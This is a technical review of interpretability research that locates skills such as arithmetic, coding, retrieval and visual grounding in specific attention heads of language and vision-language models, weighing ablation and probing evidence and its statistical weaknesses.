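With five maths heads removed, Llama-3.1-8B lost 40.6 points on GSM8K and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 60.5. Coding losses ranged from 6.9 points in the smallest Llama model to 49.0 in the smallest Qwen model, and the Qwen models could barely program afterwards. Removing the maths heads lowered the average over four general benchmarks (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU) by about one point, and removing the heads for any one skill lowered it by at most 3.7 points.

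Two controls support the maths result in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points, though the drop varied widely between draws, and did not lower the Arithmetic score. Mean ablation of the maths heads lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3 points, similar to zero ablation.

The swearing result is harder to interpret. The test has only 12 prompts, such as a request for words to filter out of a website's comments, and the search used six of them. The scores also varied a lot between runs. Because the score counts only swear words, a model that started refusing or writing asterisks would appear to have lost the ability.

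Bair and colleagues' figures give only limited support to their conclusion that skills are more localised in larger models. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B lost fewer points than Llama-3.1-8B but a larger share of its score (69 per cent, against 52 per cent). Among the Qwen models, the middle-sized one lost the most. However, five heads are 1 per cent of the heads in the smallest models and only 0.26 per cent of those in Qwen-2.5-14B, so a similar loss in the larger model suggests somewhat stronger localisation.

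The heads found on one dataset often mattered for another that tests the same skill. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the Arithmetic score by 60.2 points, and removing the Arithmetic heads lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Removing the MBPP heads lowered the HumanEval score by 15.9 points. This did not hold in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the GSM8K heads cut the GSM8K score by more than two thirds but lowered the Arithmetic score only from 51.7 to 49.7. The five heads listed for each of these two datasets did not overlap in that model.

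All four general benchmarks offer a choice of answers, while GSM8K and MBPP require the model to write out a solution. A head that the model needs for writing any long answer would therefore look specific to mathematics or coding. That explanation is unlikely for the maths heads of Llama-3.1-8B, because removing them also causes a large loss on Arithmetic, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers, as the general benchmarks do. It remains possible for the Qwen models, for which the detailed results include no Arithmetic scores.

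### Two heads that fetch the numbers

Most of the drop in Llama-3.1-8B's maths performance comes from two heads, L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16) and L15H13. Removing just these two lowered the model's GSM8K score by 35 points.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found both heads with a different method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they applied resample ablation to one component at a time to study how the earlier Llama-3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Three heads mattered for all four arithmetic operations. At the equals sign, L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L2H2 to the operator, and each copies what it reads to that position. Performance did not change when the researchers prevented these heads from passing on anything the model had gathered from earlier tokens, so each head carries information about a single token.

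This agreement is unlikely to be chance, since the two studies used different tests, methods and versions of the model. L13H18, which Nikankin and colleagues found only for multiplication, also appears on three of the four lists of GSM8K heads that Bair and colleagues produced with different search methods. L2H2 appears on none of them.

The roles of the two heads also help explain why their effects don't add up. In one run, removing only the top-ranked head, probably L15H13, lowered the score by 28.1 points. One-by-one search ranked L16H21 even higher, so if the effects added up, removing both should lower the score by at least 56 points. The actual drop was 35. A model that has lost one of the numbers cannot do the sum, so losing the other makes little further difference. Heimersheim and Nanda call this pattern an AND gate. The search still finds both heads because it rarely switches them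 off together.

The same roles suggest a modest reading of the GSM8K result, since a model that cannot fetch numbers will fail a word problem even if it has understood the problem perfectly. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found evidence that Llama-3.3-70B chooses the operations before it inserts the numbers. The plan formed mostly between layers 22 and 36, and the numbers reached the answer position around layer 40. Removing a separate set of heads involved in the planning also made accuracy collapse. When they strengthened some of these heads, the model solved about half of the problems it had previously got wrong because of an irrelevant clause. Solving a benchmark word problem therefore takes several operations in a row, and any of them can depend on a few heads.

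### A bag of heuristics

If the heads only fetch the numbers, another component must do the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to read the answer from the residual stream, and these succeeded only at the final position and from about layer 16 onwards. The components that mattered there were feed-forward networks. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of each network, were enough to keep most of the performance.

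Each of these neurons seems to follow a simple rule. One in layer 24 activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when the two numbers are equal, or when the result fits a pattern such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units. For 226 − 68, many of the rules that apply raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they put it ahead of the alternatives, though no single rule gives the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", in contrast to an algorithm such as column subtraction.

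Removing all the neurons that followed a given rule lowered accuracy on calculations to which the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95. The loss was generally smaller on other calculations. An automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When the model made a mistake, enough relevant neurons were usually active, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

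Researchers disagree about how unsystematic this process is. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses one general addition mechanism for several kinds of problem, including those about months and hours. The model first computes an ordinary sum, then converts it to a cycle such as 12 or 24. The study isolated 28 neurons that write periodic features of the sum, which suggests a more orderly process than a collection of separate rules. But the two accounts partly overlap, because a neuron that tracks the last digit of a sum could fit either one.

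Both accounts place the calculation in the feed-forward networks, and a study of harder mathematics also suggests this. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined cases in which large Llama and Qwen models gave an answer with the wrong sign. The most influential head had less than 7 per cent of the combined effect of the feed-forward networks, and removing any single head corrected none of the errors.

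Whether a small set of heads is sufficient also depends on the task. Nikankin and colleagues kept all the feed-forward networks but only six attention heads, replacing every other head's output with its average over arithmetic prompts. The model retained 96 to 98 per cent of its performance on addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90 per cent. By contrast, the task-specific heads that Bair and colleagues found were not sufficient. Unlike word problems, the prompts in Nikankin and colleagues' study all had the same four-token form, so the averages preserved whatever the model needed to recognise a calculation.

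In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ranked the heads in four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters by how much removing them disturbed the model's written reasoning, then removed the least important first. Accuracy on GSM8K word problems had halved by the time 12 to 15 per cent of the heads were gone, which gives an idea of how many heads such problems need.

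### Heads that nearly every task needs

The search sometimes returned heads whose removal hurt performance on many tasks. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them before choosing the five heads for each skill. The remaining heads are therefore specific to one skill partly because of this filter, although the method itself did not compare tasks.

Universal heads turned up in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers. Llama-3.1-8B has three. The table gives the change in points when each one is missing:

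| Head removed | GSM8K | HumanEval | HellaSwag | MMLU | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H31 | −9.1 | −68.3 | −32.4 | −4.4 | −0.9 |
| L1H29 | −77.3 | −68.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 | −77.2 | −68.3 | −47.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Without L1H29, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answered every MBPP question with a function that tests for prime numbers. Calling the three heads "universal" is a slight overstatement, since none of them was important for rhyming and the model scored almost normally on MMLU without L1H31.

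These heads complicate random controls, because drawing even one of them can change the result. Mishra removed three random early heads, one at a time, from a 7-billion-parameter model. Two of the removals made almost no difference, but the third lowered the GSM8K score by 45 points. This was a preliminary test, and Mishra did not check whether the model had lost its ability to reason or only its ability to write a usable answer.

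The distinction between universal and specific heads may not be sharp. Four of the five maths heads listed for Qwen-2.5-7B are in its first two layers, where universal heads occur, yet removing the maths heads lowered scores on the general benchmarks by only a point. Mishra tried to separate reasoning heads from generally important ones by subtracting each head's effect on comparable text without reasoning. This changed the ranking of heads no more than recalculating the new ranking on other data did. However, Mishra compared the top 5 to 20 per cent of heads, which could still include a few specific heads with large effects.

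### How stable the lists are

Bair and colleagues checked their lists against a search that removed each head of Llama-3.1-8B once. With 300 masks, the compressed-sensing method recovered an average of 67 per cent of the top two GSM8K heads, 53 per cent of the top five and 27 per cent of the top ten. With 100 masks, the figures were 50, 33 and 20 per cent.

The lists for other skills in this model are similar. All four search methods found L24H31 for coding, L11H2 for swearing and L0H29 for rhyming, but they mostly disagreed about the rest. L11H2 alone accounted for an 82 per cent loss in swearing. The evidence therefore supports one or two important heads per skill, plus others that vary with the search method, and five is a convenient number to remove.

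How researchers choose heads matters at least as much as how many they remove. *Thought Anchors* (2025) selected "receiver" heads, which focus their attention on a few sentences of a model's reasoning. Removing 128 receiver heads from a model with 1,920 heads did not significantly change its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. Removing 512 reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when 512 other heads were removed. Receiver heads matter somewhat more than average, but selecting them by attention pattern did not identify a small group on which the model depended.

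### A shared head for multiple-choice questions

Bair and colleagues also searched for heads tied to particular subjects, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They found no strong localisation in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the top five heads for each subject lowered scores by between 0.5 and 3.2 points.

In the smaller Llama models, removing a single head had a large effect, but it affected biology, chemistry and cybersecurity alike. Removing L0H22 from Llama-3.2-1B reduced its biology score from 56.5 to 26.0, which is about chance. Its chemistry, cybersecurity and MMLU scores also fell to around chance, while its GSM8K, coding and HellaSwag scores hardly changed. Llama-3.2-3B has two heads with the same effect.

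Bair and colleagues suggest that the first-layer head handles a format shared by the biology, chemistry and MMLU tests. It is very unlikely that one head stores the knowledge needed for all of them. ARC-Challenge is also multiple-choice, but its score did not fall, so the shared format must be narrower than multiple choice in general. In the usual versions of these tests, the model picks a letter on MMLU and WMDP, while the ARC evaluation compares the full text of the answers, so the head may help the model link answers to letters. Testing only the biology questions could easily have led to the mistaken conclusion that the head is specific to biology.

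### Allowing for interactions between heads

The Lasso treats interactions between heads as noise, but they are sometimes too large for that. In a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that removing six important heads together had only about a fifth of the sum of their separate effects.

ProxySPEX (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also estimates joint effects. Suppose again that heads A and B can replace each other. An additive model has one number for A and one for B. ProxySPEX can add a third for the pair, so it can represent that removing either head alone has no effect but removing both lowers the score by 40 points. There are too many combinations to test individually, but Butler and colleagues found in other tasks that when a large group of inputs has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Small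 decision trees suit this pattern because they build up combinations one member at a time. The method therefore fits a series of them to the results of masking heads at random, then extracts the strongest single and joint effects.

One experiment aimed to remove as many heads as possible from Llama-3.1-8B without losing accuracy on questions about US history. It took 96 heads in three neighbouring layers at a time and measured accuracy with 5,000 masks. ProxySPEX chose better heads to keep than the Lasso did in early, middle and late layers, and joint effects within a layer became more important in later layers. The test set had only 111 questions, so small differences between the methods mean little.

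Bair and colleagues found no advantage in modelling interactions when searching for maths heads. Removing the five heads that ProxySPEX chose after 500 evaluations lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 41.9 points, while removing the five that their own Lasso method chose after 300 lowered it by 41.1. ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage because it had a tenth of its original budget, but it also had an advantage because it only had to search layers 14 to 16, where the two main maths heads are, while the Lasso searched the whole model.

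The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Backups don't matter when looking for the few heads a model cannot do without, since a head with a good backup is not essential, but they do matter when deciding which heads to keep, to avoid removing both a head and its backup.

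## Probing studies that assign heads to perception and reasoning functions

A group based mostly at the University of Melbourne starts from a list of mental functions, such as recalling knowledge, recognising objects and making decisions, and looks for the heads that serve each one. Bair and colleagues started instead from a benchmark and looked for heads whose removal lowered the score. The Melbourne group also makes the broader claim that models divide reasoning among specialised heads, somewhat as a brain divides it among regions.

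The group has published three linked studies. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset called CogQA to study language models. *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to images with CogVision. *Attention in Space* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers spatial reasoning with CogVSR.

| Dataset | Main questions | Sub-questions | Models tested | Scoring method |
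|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogQA | 570 | 3,402 | six from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families | one classifier for all heads |
| CogVision | 1,409 | 5,744 | six from the InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families | one probe per head and function |
| CogVSR | 1,142 | 3,759 | six from the InternVL, Qwen and Llama families | one classifier for all heads |

### From one question to several labelled steps

The researchers took questions from existing benchmarks and had an OpenAI model split each one into steps that should need only one function. An example from Ma and colleagues is the multiple-choice question "What percent is 120 of 90?", which becomes four steps:

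1. What is the formula for a percentage? It is part divided by whole, times 100. The label is knowledge recall.
2. What are the part and the whole here? The part is 120 and the whole is 90. The label is semantic understanding.
3. What is the result? 120 / 90 × 100 is 133⅓. The label is maths calculation.
4. Which option corresponds to this result? It is option A. The label is decision-making.

The other four functions in CogQA are retrieval (finding something in the question), syntactic understanding, inference and logical reasoning. CogVision adds visual functions, and separates low-level perception of colours and shapes from high-level perception of objects and scenes. CogVSR adds spatial perception and relational reasoning. It also allows more than one label per step, so asking where a dog is relative to a horse counts as both spatial and high-level visual perception. CogQA and CogVision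 allow only one label per step, although many steps need several. For example, the second step above also involves finding two numbers in the question.

Three annotators checked whether the steps made sense and corrected the labels. The filtering removed between 24 and 30 per cent of the original questions. A second model answered the CogVision sub-questions again to check the first model's answers. It disagreed on 39 per cent of them, and a person settled each disagreement.

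### Two ways to score a head

In all three studies, the model answers each sub-question with the earlier steps and their answers in its prompt. The researchers record every head's output at each token of the answer. Another language model picks the most informative tokens, up to five in CogQA, and the researchers average each head's output over those tokens. If the answer is "The part is 120 and the whole is 90", the chosen tokens might be "part", "120", "whole" and "90". To each head's average, they attach the average output of all heads in the same layer, because earlier work suggested that functions vary with depth.

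For CogVision, Jiang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each head and function. A maths probe, for example, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in its input and turns it into a probability that the step is a maths step. All of its training examples were steps answered correctly, and half were maths steps, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The probe's accuracy is the head's importance score for maths.

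For CogQA, Ma and colleagues used a single classifier for all the heads, as in the CogVSR study. It compresses each head's input to 64 numbers and joins them into one long vector. It chose the right label for 75 to 85 per cent of test steps, depending on the model. To divide the credit among heads, they used a method called gradient times activation:

importance of head j for function c = average of (∂ŷ_c / ∂x_j) · x_j

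Here x_j is the input from head j and ŷ_c is the classifier's logit for function c. The gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in the input, and multiplying it by the input estimates how much the head contributed to the logit.

Suppose there are only two heads, A and B, which output the single numbers a and b. The classifier's logit for maths is 2a + 0.5b. If a is 0.1 and b is 3, A contributes 0.2 and B contributes 1.5, so B gets the higher score even though the classifier is more sensitive to A. If b were 3 on every question, B would keep that score, but its output wouldn't help identify which questions involve maths.

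When two heads carry identical information, separate probes give both the same score, but a joint classifier might split the credit between them or give nearly all of it to one.

### Accuracy without the selected heads

The researchers tested their choices by multiplying the selected heads' outputs by 0.001, which is almost zero ablation, and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. The table gives CogQA results for three functions in five of the six models. Accuracy here is the percentage of answers that stayed close to the model's original answer. Each cell gives the result first for removing random heads, then for removing the selected heads.

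| Model | Retrieval | Maths calculation | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 / 8.2 | 83.1 / 66.2 | 54.7 / 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.5 / 17.1 | 69.7 / 80.1 | 76.6 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3 / 38.2 | 60.2 / 53.2 | 20.3 / 21.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 79.4 / 21.8 | 36.3 / 16.9 | 42.2 / 26.6 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 69.4 / 15.3 | 43.8 / 43.8 | 29.7 / 0.0 |

The results are most consistent for retrieval. Removing the selected heads did far more damage than removing random ones in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen3-4B, the difference was smaller but in the same direction (84.7 against 64.7). This fits Wu and colleagues' evidence, which came from identifying retrieval heads by a completely different score.

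The evidence for the maths heads is much less convincing. Llama-3.2-3B did better with its "maths" heads removed than with random heads removed, and in Yi-1.5-6B there was no difference. Ma and colleagues suggest that some functions are spread more widely across the model, but the classifier may also have picked the wrong heads. Removing the maths heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on 100 GSM8K problems by 44 points, from 82 to 38. The study lists 59 such heads in that model, whereas Bair and colleagues produced a 41-point drop on the same benchmark by removing five heads.

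The random removals also changed nearly half of the logical-reasoning answers in Llama-3.1-8B and about four fifths of those in Qwen3-8B, although the paper describes their effect as marginal.

Ma and colleagues also tested specificity by removing the heads for one function and measuring another:

| Model and test | Random heads removed | Retrieval heads removed | Recall heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
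| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | 84.7 | 8.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge recall | 83.8 | 33.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, retrieval | 75.3 | 38.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, knowledge recall | 53.5 | 57.6 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, each set of heads mattered mainly for its own function. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the retrieval heads hurt knowledge recall slightly more than removing the recall heads did, although removing the recall heads had the larger effect on a second measure of how far the answers changed. The retrieval heads in this model are clearly important, but they don't seem to be specific to retrieval.

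CogVision reports similarly mixed results. Jiang and colleagues removed the top tenth of heads for each function. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy fell to 1.3 per cent on inference steps and to zero on maths steps, compared with 85.3 and 65.9 per cent when random heads were removed. In the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the maths heads made almost no difference (72.5 against 72.9 per cent). The paper describes the differences as statistically significant in nearly all cases, but 11 of its 48 comparisons have a p-value above 0.05.

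In CogVSR, Ma and colleagues report that removing spatial-perception heads reduced accuracy on spatial steps to 37.9 per cent in InternVL3-2B, 44.7 in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and 57.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores reported for removing random heads, 61.37, 74.95 and 80.04, match the paper's scores for the unmodified models to two decimal places. Removing random heads is unlikely to have left all three scores unchanged, so these may be the intact models' scores. If so, the losses don't show that the selected heads matter more than others.

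### Losses on ordinary benchmarks

CogVision also includes a test on questions from outside the dataset. Jiang and colleagues removed high-level visual heads and tested the models on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures that require general knowledge. They removed maths heads for Clevr-Math, which involves counting simple coloured objects. They sampled 200 questions, and the scores are percentages:

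| Model | OK-VQA, before → after | Clevr-Math, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 |
| Gemma, smaller | 21 → 18 | 14 → 14 |
| Gemma, larger | 20 → 21 | 14 → 13 |

The paper reports a significant drop across all models, but on OK-VQA only Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost more than three points. On Clevr-Math, two models lost nearly all of their score, one lost 11 points and one improved. The Gemma models' scores were already so low that they could not fall much further.

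The contrast between the two Qwen models may arise partly because the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-3B to compare ways of choosing tokens and building the probe's input. The final settings may therefore suit that model best.

The downstream results for CogQA and CogVSR are more uniform, but general damage to a model can also cause large drops. In CogQA, removing retrieval heads reduced both Llama models' scores to zero on 49 questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage. In CogVSR, removing spatial-perception heads lowered scores from 62–66 per cent to 18–24 per cent on VSR, which tests whether a model can judge if a statement about a picture is true. A model that could no longer perceive space but could still answer "true" or "false" should get about half right. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models often stopped giving usable answers. None of the three studies reports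 a random-head comparison for these downstream tests.

In one CogQA example, a model without its maths heads still planned correctly how to solve a pair of equations, but it calculated 4 × 27 as 100. In CogVision, a model without its high-level visual heads looked at a picture of soup and a sandwich and reported only the sandwich. Both errors fit the heads' labels. A model without its heads for understanding language made an error that does not fit their label, replying "Your answer here", which it had copied from the answer template in its prompt.

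### Gains from strengthening heads

If a head serves a function, strengthening it might improve that function. All three studies tried this. For each head, the researchers subtracted its average output on wrongly answered questions from its average on correctly answered ones. This gives a direction associated with being right, and they pushed the head's output a small distance along it:

new output = old output + α · σ · direction

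Here σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push.

Ma and colleagues' largest gain in the CogQA study was on the passage questions, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 51.0 to 69.4 per cent (from 25 to 34 correct answers out of 49). The other three models gained between two and four answers. On the 100 GSM8K problems, strengthening maths heads gained two answers in each Llama model, one in Qwen3-4B and none in Qwen3-8B. Strengthening the semantic-understanding heads worked about as well, so these gains provide little evidence that the maths heads have a special role.

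The gains with images are smaller. Jiang and colleagues highlight a rise from 88.5 to 91.7 per cent on visual-knowledge steps in InternVL3-8B, which is three more correct answers out of 96. Across six models and three outside benchmarks, the changes ranged from −0.5 to +3 points and averaged about one. By comparison, the unmodified models' OK-VQA scores differ by 8 to 16 points between this experiment and the removal experiment, presumably because the questions or prompts were different. In CogVSR, gains on four spatial benchmarks ranged from 0.2 to 1.3 points, with 200 questions in each.

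No study strengthened random heads for comparison. The direction is also calculated from correct and incorrect answers, so it could improve accuracy in a general way, for example by making the model more likely to follow the answer format.

Ma and colleagues found fewer heads for spatial functions than for others and suggested that this scarcity helps explain why the models struggle with spatial tasks. They also tried to activate spatial heads by using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw boxes and masks around the relevant objects in the picture, so that the model would have less to recognise. This raised InternVL3-2B's accuracy on spatial steps from 61.4 to 71.8 per cent, and more heads passed the threshold for spatial functions in the two models they illustrate.

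The improvement is substantial but is weak evidence about heads, because boxes make a spatial question easier whatever happens inside the model. Gemini also received both the question and the answer, with instructions to mark the objects mentioned in either, so a box could reveal the answer to a question such as which vehicle is in front of a bus.

### Shared heads and dependent steps

The researchers do not claim that each head serves only one function. Jiang and colleagues report that 18 per cent of the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B served more than one of the eight functions. If a random tenth of the heads were chosen for each function, about 33 per cent of the selected heads would serve more than one. So if the 18 per cent refers to the same top tenth, the functions share fewer heads than they would by chance. That supports some division of labour, but it could also arise if different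 functions are easiest to decode at different depths.

In the CogQA study's importance scores, heads for inference, logical reasoning and decision-making tended to group together, while maths heads formed a separate group in the Llama and Qwen models.

Both studies also claim that the heads form a hierarchy in which simple functions support complex ones. To test this, the researchers removed heads for an early function and let the model work through a chain of steps, using its own answers as input to the later ones. They counted only later steps that the intact model had answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing retrieval heads lowered accuracy on all four kinds of later step to zero. Removing the heads for syntactic understanding did not impair logical reasoning or decision-making, so removing many heads does not always make later steps fail.

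In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing heads had less selective effects. Jiang and colleagues removed the heads for each of five early functions in turn, and each removal lowered accuracy on maths, inference and decision-making by 27 to 83 points.

These experiments mostly show that the questions have a hierarchy. If the model misreads 120 as 20 in the percentage question, it will get the wrong answer even if its maths heads work perfectly. Slight general damage would also accumulate along the chain. If a removal left each step 80 per cent likely to be right, only 41 per cent of four-step chains would be entirely right. Supplying the correct earlier answers while keeping the early heads switched off would separate these effects from a real dependence between heads.

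### Information that a head carries but the model may not use

Even when a probe can read a label from a head's output, the head may only have copied that information from another component, and later layers may not use it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026), for example, reports that several families of vision-language models held reliable visual evidence internally but made too little use of it. Making that evidence explicit raised their accuracy without any training.

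A probe can also miss an essential head. The two heads that fetch numbers for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B copy values from the prompt. A model must copy values for both retrieval and calculation, so a probe trained to distinguish the two might give such heads a low score. This could be one reason removing 59 probe-selected heads did about as much damage as removing five chosen by their effect on accuracy.

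The labels may also reflect how a question is worded. The last step of the percentage question asks which option matches the result, and decision-making steps in other published examples also ask "which option". Calculations end in numbers, and the probes read each head while the model is writing its answer, so a head that only detects numbers could look like a maths head. Decision-making steps also tend to come last, when the prompt contains the most earlier text.

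To address the point about wording, Jiang and colleagues compared the lengths and most common words of sub-questions for the eight functions. They found wide overlap and concluded that there were no systematic differences in surface form. They also argue that the link between some functions and images is inherent to those functions, not a flaw in the dataset.

Their comparison makes the simplest version of the objection less likely, but a classifier can combine many weak clues even when the groups overlap on each one. They do not report training a classifier on the words of the sub-questions alone, which would show how well the label can be predicted from their wording. The importance scores changed noticeably when they left the main question or the earlier steps out of the prompt, so the scores depend partly on the surrounding text, even when the requested function is the same.

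A separate problem is that the probe's input includes the layer average, which is the same for every head in the layer. The probe could identify maths steps from this average alone, so a head could score highly even if its own output contained nothing about maths.

Jiang and colleagues defend the layer average by showing that it helps them find heads that matter in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When they selected maths heads without it, removing those heads had little effect, leaving accuracy at 85.4 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent after removing random heads. When they selected maths heads with it, removing them reduced accuracy to 2.4 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for random heads.

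This shows that the layer average improves the selection, but also that the heads' own outputs poorly predicted which ones mattered for maths. The probes may have been finding important layers more than important heads. A tenth of this model's heads is about 58, enough to fill more than three of its 36 layers, and removing most of the heads in a few layers could do more damage than removing 58 scattered ones. Comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers would test this.

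The problem affects some functions more than others. In the same experiments, Jiang and colleagues selected inference heads without the layer average, using only the last token of each answer. Removing those heads lowered accuracy to 7.6 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent when random heads were removed. For inference in this model, the heads' outputs alone were enough to identify a group that the model depended on.

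## Heads that find and carry visual information in vision-language models

When a question refers to one object in a picture, researchers know which image tokens the model should attend to, so heads that find things are easier to score than heads that make inferences or decisions. Most studies of visual search score a head by how much attention it gives to the right part of the picture, and the better ones then remove the heads to test whether the model depends on them. All of these studies count heads in the language model, not the vision encoder.

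### Drawing a box from three attention maps

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, studied visual grounding, the task of locating the object in an image that a phrase such as "the third banana from the right" describes. They looked at the attention from the last token of the phrase to each image token. This attention was too noisy to be useful when averaged over all heads, but a few individual heads consistently highlighted the right object.

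They find these "localisation heads" without using the object's true position:

1. For each head, they add up the attention that the last text token gives to the whole image, average this over 1,000 pictures, and drop the heads with low totals. The threshold for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, is 0.24.
2. For each picture, they lay out the head's attention as a grid, mark the squares with above-average attention, and group touching squares into clusters. They then calculate the spatial entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of marked squares in cluster i.
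3. They note which ten of the remaining heads have the lowest entropy on each picture, and keep the three heads that appear in this group most often.

The entropy is 0 if 12 marked squares form a single cluster, and 1.04 if they form clusters of six, three and three. Low entropy therefore means that the head attends mostly to one compact area.

To locate an object, Kang and colleagues smooth the three attention maps, add them together, and draw a box around the strongest area. They count the box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. On RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each pick out one object, 87.2 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-13B's boxes were correct, compared with 65.0 per cent for the best earlier training-free method. Shikra-13B, which has the same base language model but was also trained to write box coordinates, reached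 87.8 per cent.

Both selection rules matter. Selecting heads by total attention alone reduced accuracy to 23.9 per cent, and selecting them by entropy alone reduced it to 31.3 per cent. Choosing the best three heads afresh for each picture gave 67.4 per cent, which is worse than using a fixed set, because a compact cluster of attention can be on the wrong object. The fixed set's advantage is good evidence that particular heads consistently find the right object. Using five heads instead of three lowered the average score for outlining objects across ten models from 67.1 to 58.9.

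Kang and colleagues showed that an outside program can read an object's location from three heads. They did not remove any heads, so they did not show that the model itself relies on those three to answer questions.

### Removing the heads that attend to the right object

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, tested this reliance directly. They asked models to write the coordinates of a box around an object and scored each head while the model was writing:

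score of a head = its total attention to image tokens inside the true box, averaged over answer tokens and pictures

The paper calls the 20 highest-scoring heads Visual Retrieval Heads. They make up 1.7 to 2.6 per cent of the 1,152 or 784 heads in each of the four models it studies most closely. The table shows these models' grounding accuracy on RefCOCO after zero ablation.

| Model | Intact | 20 random heads removed | Top 5 removed | Top 10 removed | Top 20 removed |
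|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 |

Removing the top 20 heads lowered seven other models' scores to between 5.0 and 21.4 per cent, while removing 20 random heads lowered them by at most 8 points. Without its top heads, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote properly formatted boxes but put them in the wrong place.

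Removing the top head from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its score by about one point and removing the top five lowered it by seven, but removing the next five as well lowered it by another 70. One likely explanation is that several of these heads do the same thing, so performance drops sharply only when too few are left.

Park, Choi and colleagues then removed the same 20 heads and tested the four models on seven question-answering benchmarks, covering attributes, spatial relations, counting and visual mathematics. Every score fell by 9 to 41 points, while removing random heads raised or lowered scores by less than 5 points. The largest loss was on Spatial457, where Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 78.2 to 36.9. These results are much stronger evidence than CogVision provided for its high-level visual heads.

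All seven benchmarks involve pictures, so the results do not show whether the heads are specific to vision. The random control is also fairly weak, because the top 20 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B all lie in layers 14 to 19, while the random heads could come from anywhere in the model.

Removing Visual Retrieval Heads damaged grounding more than removing localisation heads or three other kinds of retrieval head. This comparison favours the new method, because Park, Choi and colleagues ran it on RefCOCO after choosing their scoring rule by testing which variant found the heads whose removal did the most damage on RefCOCO.

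The rule for choosing heads also matters less when more heads are removed. With 20 heads removed, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 20.4 per cent when the researchers chose heads by attention from the answer tokens and 51.1 per cent when they used attention from the prompt. With 50 heads removed, the scores were 9.3 and 7.2 per cent. The two rules may find many of the same heads but rank them differently.

### Finding evidence in long documents

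Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test to long mixtures of text and pictures. Wu and colleagues had scored heads by whether they attended to the token that the model was copying, but a photograph contains no such token. Li and colleagues therefore measure attention from the question to the evidence:

score = attention to the evidence with the real question − attention to the evidence with the question "N/A"

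The subtraction removes the attention a head would give the evidence regardless of the question. If a head gives the evidence 0.30 of its attention with the real question and 0.25 with "N/A" instead, it scores 0.05.

The tests covered six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families. The needle was a sentence, a picture of a sentence, a whole image, or a small image pasted into a larger one. Between 4.4 and 10.2 per cent of heads accounted for half of the total positive score. This share measures how concentrated attention to the needle is, but not whether the model uses that attention.

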